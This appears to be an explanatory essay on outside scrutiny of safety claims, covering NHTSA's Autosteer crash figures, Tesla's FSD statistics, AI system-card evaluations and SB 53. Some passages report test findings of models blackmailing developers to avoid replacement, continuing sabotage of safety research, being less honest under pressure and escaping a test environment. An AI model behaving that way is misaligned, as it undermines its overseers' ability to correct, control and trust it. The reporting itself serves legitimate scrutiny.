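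The 8,881 cars with a gap between their readings drove about 59 million miles in that gap, 2.6 times as many as NHTSA counted for them before installation. The crash rate for these cars rose by about 60% after Autosteer was installed if all those miles came before installation, but fell by about 77% if they all came after. Whitfield found that the missing miles were heavily concentrated in cars with very few recorded "before" miles, which suggested to him that NHTSA had undercounted miles before installation more severely than miles after it.

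NHTSA had also written that about a third of the cars had been driven before they received Autosteer. Whitfield counted 28,904 such cars, or two-thirds of the total. NHTSA had included "before" miles for only about half of them. For 11 cars it had subtracted miles from the "after" total, though this made almost no difference. Whitfield pointed out that the apparent benefit of Autosteer would have been larger if more of the installation readings had been missing.

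### Why the complete records do not prove the opposite

For the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, 13% of the total, the rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles. Whitfield also ran a logistic regression, a method for estimating how a factor changes the odds of an event. After adjusting for mileage, the estimated odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer installed, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.57 to 3.8. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to flaws in the records.

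Whitfield had a reason to distrust the data, because the regression also showed that cars driven further were less likely to crash. He suggested that repairs might explain this, since a crashed car spends time off the road and covers fewer miles. But he also thought the records might be too inaccurate to measure the effect of Autosteer.

The data also covered only cars that survived long enough to receive Autosteer, so it would leave out cars destroyed in earlier crashes but could include cars destroyed later. This would make the crash rate before installation look too low. Of the 86 cars that had an airbag crash before installation, 83 were back on the road afterwards, as one would expect if most of the wrecked cars were missing.

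NHTSA could have checked whether crash rates changed for some other reason, such as emergency braking or drivers getting used to their cars, by comparing these cars with Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot. But it had asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot. Insurance records were no clearer. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body that Whitfield cites, found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no statistically significant change in other claims, including those for injuries.

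Whitfield's work also reached the Bielefeld list. In Ladkin (2019), *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, the list's co-founder linked to the researchers' account in the RISKS Digest. Two days later, Bishop (2019), under the same title, tried to correct the figures for the whole fleet. He assumed that the fleet's crash rate before Autosteer was installed was about the same as the rate in the complete records, and used 0.90 crashes per million miles, which he took as the top of the likely range. At that rate, 86 crashes imply about 96 million "before" miles, 31 million more than NHTSA counted. He subtracted the extra miles from the "after" total, got an "after" rate of 0.93, and concluded that Autosteer made "little or no difference".

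The subtraction looks like a mistake, because NHTSA had left most of the missing miles out of both totals. Without it, the "after" rate stays at 0.81, still close to Bishop's "before" rate, so his conclusion holds, but only if the 5,714 cars were typical of the rest. His conclusion is more cautious than saying the rate fell 40% or rose 59%.

### The replies, and how long the claim stood

NHTSA had partly retreated before Whitfield saw the data. On 2 May 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Chief Contradicts Tesla Safety Claims on Autopilot* (2018), the agency called its comparison "cursory" and said it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". It had only wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, which could have been a reason to investigate further. An inflated "before" rate is an especially serious error in such a check because it can hide a real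 increase.

By then, the claim had stood without qualification for more than 15 months. Safety Research & Strategies credits journalists with forcing the agency's statement. Whitfield's lawsuit was already under way, but his reanalysis came nine months later, so it cannot have prompted the statement. He found the arithmetical error, which NHTSA had not mentioned in May.

When he published it, NHTSA said it was "reviewing the report" with interest and would comment "as appropriate" (Insurance Journal, 2019). The investigator and the reviewer responsible for the original work had not responded to his invitations to discuss it. The agency's closing report still contains the 40% sentence, uncorrected.

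Tesla replied that Whitfield's data covered only about 1% of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot, and repeated that NHTSA had found no defect. Tesla was right that the data were old, but the 40% figure came from the same data, and Tesla had cited that figure only the year before. Smith, the law professor, blamed an overworked agency for a rough calculation that "probably took on greater significance than anyone intended". Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, was much less forgiving. He thought the 40% claim had ended any momentum towards regulating Autopilot.

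### Tesla's quarterly figures and Goodall's adjustment

In 2018 Tesla started publishing its own crash rates. For the last quarter of that year, it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.6 million miles in Teslas driven without it. Unlike NHTSA's figures, these were based on whether the system was actually in use, but they mixed very different kinds of driving.

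People used Autopilot mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that every car, with or without Autopilot, crashes once per 4 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere. Drivers using Autopilot drive 90% of their miles on highways, and other drivers drive 50% of theirs there. The Autopilot group will then have one crash per 3.1 million miles and the other group one per 1.6 million. These rates look much like Tesla's result, although Autopilot has no effect in the example.

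In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council estimated how much road type affected Tesla's crash comparison. Goodall took the share of highway driving from a separate study that had recorded everyday trips in the same Tesla models. Tesla's figures implied a 43% lower crash rate with Autopilot than with a lower level of automation. After Goodall adjusted for road type, the difference was 10%.

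He then used surveys of Tesla owners to adjust for age, because crash rates vary by age. This raised Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. He could not compare them directly with the general public's because Tesla had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to count. His 10% figure is also an estimate, because it uses a sample of drivers to represent Tesla's whole fleet. Tesla could have calculated the split from its own records.

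### Full Self-Driving and the average American car

In November 2025 Tesla published a new safety report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets but still needs an attentive driver. This time Tesla separated highways from other roads, a distinction Goodall had shown to be important. Others had asked for it too, so the change cannot be traced to him. Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions with FSD than the US average.

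Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, went through the fine print within days. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objected most strongly to the comparison with an average American car, which is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety equipment. Almost any new car would do well against it. Tesla's highway figures show how much depends on the choice:

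| Highway driving | Miles per major collision | Apparent advantage of FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD | 8.9 million | |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 5 million | 1.8 times |
| Average US car | 1.5 million | 5.9 times |

Even the 1.8 may be too high. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before impact, while NHTSA requires companies to report crashes if it was on within 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD in a dangerous situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla does not count that crash against FSD. Tesla also does not receive data automatically when a crash destroys the car's transmitter, so the worst crashes may be missing. Drivers may also use FSD mostly on easier trips. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

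One of Koopman's points was weaker than the others. He suspected that Tesla had left dangerous rural roads out of its highway category, because Tesla's baseline has about three times as many crashes per mile off highways as on them, while government data show nearly twice as many deaths per mile on rural roads as on urban ones. These figures do not really conflict, since rural roads are not the same as highways, and slow city traffic can produce many collisions with few deaths.

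Koopman also pointed out another flaw in Tesla's baseline. The company counted its own crashes when an airbag or similar device went off, but the national figures included cars that had merely been towed away. In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation based partly on interviews with 11 traffic-safety researchers. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, the investigation found that Tesla's statistics were inflated about threefold. Reuters also found that Tesla had given the disputed figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*).

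On 16 June two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), cites Koopman's blog post on the destroyed transmitters and Tesla's redaction of its crash reports. The senators relied on Reuters for most of the other flaws. The letter is a rare documented case of a critic's influence, although the senators could only ask NHTSA to act.

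### What Tesla published in 2026

By February 2026 Tesla was reporting 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in North America, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many collisions, chance would shift the rate by only a few per cent. The critics object to what Tesla counts and what it compares the rate with, so more miles will not settle the dispute.

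Tesla made a more careful case when it asked European regulators for exemptions from their rules. Its evidence page, *Article 39*, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, and reports the results separately by road type. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that the results are "observational associations" rather than proof of cause.

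The same page reports that FSD caused no collisions in 793,000 miles of testing by Tesla's engineers in Europe. By the 3/r rule used earlier for failure-free software, this gives 95% confidence only that FSD causes fewer than one collision per 264,000 miles or so. Tesla estimates that average American cars have one major collision per 505,000 miles off the highway, so the test is too short to show that FSD does better. EVwire reported that in September Tesla added results from about 70,000 European customers and claimed 4.1 times fewer crashes, again compared with its own manually driven cars.

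Tesla has kept the comparison that Koopman criticised. On its safety report page, it still gives a US average and concedes that its assumptions may raise or lower that figure. It describes the comparison between Teslas as "the most direct", but calls the overall improvement in safety "clear and undeniable". In late November 2026, Tesla was still advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla.

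Motorhead also points out that non-highway driving grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. By Tesla's baseline figures, that shift alone would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7%. The mix of road types made Autopilot look safer than it was in 2018, but it could now make FSD look worse than it is to a critic who tracks only the overall rate.

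## AI system cards: do the test results support the safety conclusions?

Readers of AI system cards mostly accept the published scores and argue about whether a model with such scores is safe to release, whereas Tesla's critics had to work out what the company had counted and what it had left out.

### From a score to a safety conclusion

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. To base a safety claim on one, a developer needs the model's score, a threshold, and a reason why a score below the threshold means the model is safe.

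Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. Specialists answer 40 correctly, so the developer sets the threshold at 40. If the model gets 25, the developer can argue that it knows less than the specialist a terrorist group would otherwise have to recruit. If the model gets 60, that argument no longer works. The model might still be harmless, because answering questions about viruses is much easier than growing one, but the developer has to show this some other way, such as by testing whether novices with the model do any better in a laboratory than novices with a search engine.

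The score can also be too low. Testers may have given the model only one try at each question, withheld tools that a real user would have, or marked good answers wrong because of their formatting. A dangerous model can look safe when testers do a poor job of bringing out its best performance, a task called elicitation.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety. In 2025 he started a second site about the companies' capability evaluations, because he thought some experts knew how weak the evaluations were but nobody had written it up. On 9 June he summarised his complaints in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), posted on his blog and on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain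 why their results indicated safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking.

Stein-Perlman's clearest example was OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning that scores were getting too close to the maximum to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 had dangerous abilities, and certainly didn't rule them out. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think otherwise, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, but it didn't give one or say what result would have changed its mind.

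He found similar gaps elsewhere:

| Developer, model and risk | What the developer reported | What it left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | How people score, and what score would be dangerous |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Many tests, often with a "threshold" | What most thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |
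| OpenAI, Deep Research, hacking | 70% on professional-level challenges | What score would be dangerous |
| Google DeepMind, its models generally, hacking | Fairly low scores | Where the thresholds were |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, hacking | 2 of 4 network challenges solved, and "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks | How high, given that Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three |

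Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, a model it thought might be dangerous. As Stein-Perlman noted, this does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe, because both models could be capable enough to be dangerous.

He also compared Anthropic's successive cards. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company said that one set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it said that its models were below the threshold on those tests and did not mention its earlier warning.

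Anyone could check most of this by reading the cards, so Stein-Perlman did not need access to the companies' test records. He found that the cards left out reasons for their safety conclusions, but he did not show that o3 or Sonnet 4 could help someone build a weapon. He accepted that the low scores in Google DeepMind's hacking tests were evidence of safety.

### How elicitation changes a score

Stein-Perlman's other complaint was that the companies underestimated their models' capabilities by testing them badly. This was harder to establish, since developers publish little about how they elicit those capabilities. He called his own examples "cherry-picked".

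One example comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On a subset of these tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's scores were lower because its testing had drawn out less of the model's ability, but he allowed that the company might have had a good excuse and wanted it to explain.

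Meta tested its models on hacking tasks without letting them use tools or reason step by step. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, the models still weren't dangerous hackers, so Meta reached a true conclusion from a test that could not support it. In the next version of its tests, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

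Google DeepMind gave its model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability, and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

#### What extra attempts do

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

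1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.15 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 0.73. So if Google DeepMind's score had been a simple success rate on equally hard tasks, allowing eight attempts would have been enough to produce a jump of that size without any change to the model.

Real tasks vary in difficulty. The table shows three hypothetical models that each solve an average of 15 out of 100 tasks with one attempt per task.

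| How the model performs | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 15% of the time | 15% | 56% | 80% |
| Solves 20 tasks half the time and the other 80 about 6% of the time | 15% | 41% | 58% |
| Always solves the same 15 tasks and never the others | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A reader who sees only the single-attempt score cannot tell these models apart. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. Such a model would pass about 65% of the time under that rule. But according to Stein-Perlman, both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks by June 2025.

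He argued that real users often get many attempts or can easily pick out the best result. That is a good argument for hacking and programming, where it is usually obvious whether something worked, but a weaker one for biology. A failed attempt to grow a virus can take weeks and use up scarce materials, and a novice may not be able to tell what went wrong. A score based on ten attempts could therefore overstate the danger.

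### Who answered him

The LessWrong post received 13 comments, five from Stein-Perlman and eight from five other people. None of those five people said they worked for a company he had criticised, though most used pseudonyms.

One commenter supported Stein-Perlman on elicitation, claiming that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that anyone who could not get it to do so lacked the skill. Another defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that existing tests did not require long memory or continuous learning, so a model could do very well on them and still be of little practical use. This defence is reasonable, and it is the kind of explanation Stein-Perlman wanted from the companies. But the same commenter admitted that it makes it hard to understand why Anthropic considered Opus 4 potentially dangerous and Sonnet 4 not.

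A newcomer to the forum complained that Anthropic had given almost no detail about tests in which Claude blackmailed developers who tried to replace it. Anthropic later published a fuller account, and Stein-Perlman added a link to it. The press had covered the blackmail heavily by then, so the forum comment probably did not prompt Anthropic to publish the account.

Stein-Perlman was unsure how much this mattered, and wrote in a comment headed "So what?" that he did not expect test results to much affect companies' safeguards or their decisions to train and release models.

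### The companies start relying on safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards prevent people from using that ability. Until May 2025, the leading companies relied on the first argument. Then Anthropic released Opus 4 and said it might have dangerous biological capabilities. By late August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying the same about their most powerful models. They now relied mainly on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and on security measures to stop thieves from copying the models.

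The dates suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI were responding, at least in part, to each new model scoring higher than the last. Anthropic made the change on 22 May, 18 days before Stein-Perlman's post, and OpenAI had written in April that its models were close to the line. Critics who had said that the test results didn't rule out danger may have had some effect on the decisions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind made over the summer, but stronger models are enough to explain those decisions.

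Google DeepMind's reporting also changed little in the weeks after the post. Stein-Perlman had complained that the company did not compare Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology scores with human performance. The 27 June version of its report still compared the model only with other Gemini models.

The new argument made one of Stein-Perlman's complaints less important, because a company that treats a model as dangerous no longer has to prove that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the company may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the necessary safeguards, because the question is then "less load-bearing" for its assessment of risk.

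Outsiders can check some safeguards better than others. Anyone with an account can try to get past a classifier, and many people do, but outsiders cannot test whether a company's security would keep out professional thieves. Anthropic conceded in the card that a determined, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

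#### The same dispute at a higher threshold

Anthropic still bases its safety conclusion about a more serious threat on the model's lack of ability. The threat is that a model could replace the few specialists able to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

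The strongest evidence against that conclusion came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the six teams included specialists in plant disease, but two of the other three teams did better than all of them. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long.

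Anthropic wrote that access to the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, those without a specialist would have taken the top two places one time in five even if the finishing order were random. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weakness at coming up with new ideas and recovering from serious errors. It also restricted the public version's access to advanced biology, because it thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. A reader can reasonably think Anthropic drew the line in the wrong place, but only because it published the result that casts doubt on its conclusion.

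### Checking the reports against a list

Stein-Perlman had chosen his examples by hand. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) offered a more systematic comparison. The three researchers checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a list of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. All three researchers had helped write the list, and two of them worked at GovAI.

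Two authors usually graded each test separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. They do not cite Stein-Perlman's post, so their study is a largely separate check on his complaint.

At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but individual tests met fewer. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. None of the three companies' reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the conclusion. Stein-Perlman had correctly pointed out the last of these omissions.

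Reed and colleagues also added the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did.

The format of that test, the Virology Capabilities Test, can also hide progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. In the harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached its limit. The test makers published their recommendation to use the harder version after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. But anyone who relied on the report would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous ability.

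The authors acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades and that companies may have legitimate reasons for leaving things out. An example question might help an attacker or end up in the training data of future models, and a company that weighs many kinds of evidence together may struggle to name one decisive score in advance. The authors suggested that companies publish a single question with the sensitive parts removed and let an independent party check whatever they could not disclose.

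Independent evaluators' reports have gaps too. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much context they gave, from 0 (none) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86, with particularly low scores for describing what access evaluators had (0.35) and how they were selected and paid (0.15). Developers' reports averaged about 0.8, and those from outside evaluators and government institutes about 1.0. These scores measure only disclosure, so a well-run evaluation could score poorly.

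### Simula's reading of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It published its main findings in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

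The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, private evaluation methods or very large computing budgets, and others used settings the public could not select. When Simula published its summary, outsiders could not even try, because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut both models down for all users. The researchers also noted that irreproducible results were common across the industry.

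Their more serious charge was that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The main example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Simula, the institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than earlier versions to compromise safety research.

This leaves out the important fact that the institute started the sabotage itself. It gave the model a record of an AI agent sabotaging a research task, written as if the model were that agent, and checked whether the model would continue. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Without such a record, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. The institute called the increase "noteworthy" but was unsure what it implied for ordinary use.

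Simula's criticism of the headline was reasonable, though. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The card's executive summary was also reassuring about alignment and did not mention the 14% result, which appeared on page 130.

Simula's other examples are weaker. It reported that the model handled self-harm worse than before, but Anthropic had acknowledged this in the executive summary. It also reported that the model was worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. On coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored worse than one of its two predecessors but better than the other, and it had the best result so far on an outside company's benchmark.

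Anthropic originally put the risk from misalignment at "low" in the card's executive summary, which sounded worse than the "very low" in the detailed assessment. It corrected the summary on 25 June and recorded the change at the front of the card.

Anthropic stated some declines plainly in its card for the next version, Mythos 5.1. In the opening pages, it described the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and disclosed that the model had escaped its test environment to read files. This is closer to what Simula wanted, but there is no sign that Simula's report prompted it.

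### The safeguard that users could not see

Simula also criticised a measure that reduced the model's performance without any notice to users. Other readers had already got Anthropic to change the measure by the time Simula published its summary.

When someone asked Fable 5 for help with hacking or dangerous biology, the system switched to a weaker model and told the user. Anthropic said in the original card that it would handle requests about building the most advanced language models differently, by making Fable 5's answers less effective in a way that would "not be visible to the user". It said it was worried about speeding up rival developers who might not have adequate safeguards. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

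Members of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, began discussing the document that day in the thread *System Card*, and one of them quoted the passage 52 minutes after the thread started. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that Anthropic had left the measure out of its launch announcement, which did describe the visible measures.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that several well-known researchers and policy experts objected. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that Anthropic would secretly withdraw a tool he needed for his work. In his newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that the company was entitled to use visible filters, even if they frustrated users. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that the policy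 would hold back everyone except the company in the lead, because Anthropic could still use its best model to build better ones.

Hidden interference would also have made outside testing less reliable. A researcher who asked Fable 5 to design a training system and got a poor answer could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened the answer. An independent test might then have underestimated the model's abilities, and careful elicitation could not have corrected the error.

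Anthropic backed down on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, according to Fortune (2026). It apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced its explanation to developers. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It had chosen a hidden safeguard so that it could release it sooner and target it more narrowly, with very few false alarms. Anthropic would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for hacking and biology, and it warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. It revised the card on 11 June and listed the changes.

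The critics' influence is much clearer here than in the shift to safeguards. They objected to a specific feature, and within about a day Anthropic removed it and apologised. The company did not name any of them, and newspapers had taken up the story, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a sudden reversal. The critics were in a strong position because many of them were customers and the fix was fairly easy. Willison and others would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, but the company only made it visible.

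### The defence of long, candid cards

Nearly everything critics held against Anthropic in June 2026 came from its own system card. The company disclosed the hidden measure before anyone discovered it, and published the UK institute's unfavourable results in the institute's own words. Simula credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compared with rivals and on test questions that had leaked into the training data. A company that published a short card with only its best scores would have given critics much less to object to.

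Judging companies by the amount of criticism they attract can penalize those that disclose more. Reed and colleagues chose their three reports partly because these were among the most detailed available. Some other developers had published too little to compare, or no report at all for their main models. If the public punishes companies for admitting weaknesses, their lawyers will advise them to disclose less.

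The defence has limits. Anthropic disclosed the hidden measure in a 319-page document but left it out of the announcement that most people would read. Thousands of readers looking for something to quote can find such a passage quickly, but noticing a doubtful inference about a biology test takes more time and knowledge. Few people do that work regularly. One is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed so many cards that he now concentrates on what is new in each. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's conclusion about automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". He could do so within days of the model's release only because Anthropic had already published the card, and AI developers have not always published cards that promptly.

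## AI safety reports that came late, and a complaint under California law

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and published a model card for it 22 days later, on 16 April. Outsiders could notice the delay without access to the model or any knowledge of biology or hacking. Comparing a company's conduct with its published promises is the easiest kind of checking for them to do. The difficulty is usually the wording, because a company that promises to report on "significant" or "frontier" models also decides which models those are.

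### Three disputes in 2025

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and five other companies promised the White House they would publish safety reports for significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. Neither promise had legal force or set a deadline for reporting on a particular model.

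In early April 2025, TechCrunch reported that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card. Google replied that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one later that month, but the card was so short that it annoyed several policy researchers, and Google added results from its dangerous-capability tests later that spring. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. The card did come out before general release in June, as Google had promised, but that is a poor defence because calling a model experimental doesn't reduce the harm it can do to or through its users.

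OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was among those who objected. On 15 April, the company issued a new version of its safety framework. In the accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself promises this information for "major deployments".

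OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. It argued that the model was less capable than o3, which it released two days later with a full card. If o3 was safe enough, a weaker model probably was too. But readers had to trust OpenAI's comparison. In May OpenAI opened a web page of safety test results, such as those for harmful content and attempts to get around its rules. The page included GPT-4.1, but OpenAI never published a separate card for the model.

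xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report at all. Within a week Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, which gave them a motive, but they also knew what such a report involves, and Marks conceded that his own company's practices had problems. An adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, without explaining the delay. It had also missed its own deadline in May for finishing its safety framework, as a watchdog group called the Midas Project had pointed out.

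The critics were right about the dates in all three cases, but it is harder to say what they achieved. Google had already said it would publish a card, and OpenAI's web page covered many models besides GPT-4.1. xAI may have given in to pressure, but it never said so.

### Reporting in 2026

The leading American companies now usually publish a card on the day of release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. The rest of the industry discloses much less. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

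| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

The "information sharing" grade depends only partly on safety reports. Its ten indicators include whether a company completed the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Four of the nine companies did not return the survey. A company could therefore publish excellent model cards and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

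Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add their own controls. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and cited the rising response rate as evidence. The higher rate shows that companies care about their grades, but not that they have changed their safety practices.

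### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, turned some of these promises into legal duties in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take a great deal of computing power to train. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

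A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it releases the model. Calling a public release "experimental" would probably not excuse a 22-day delay. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

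State senator Scott Wiener based the bill on the principle of "trust, but verify", which came from a group of experts convened by the governor. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that under this principle, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check what the companies say. Legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The final law in most respects holds each company to whatever that company wrote down, and does not tell it which safeguards to adopt.

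### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

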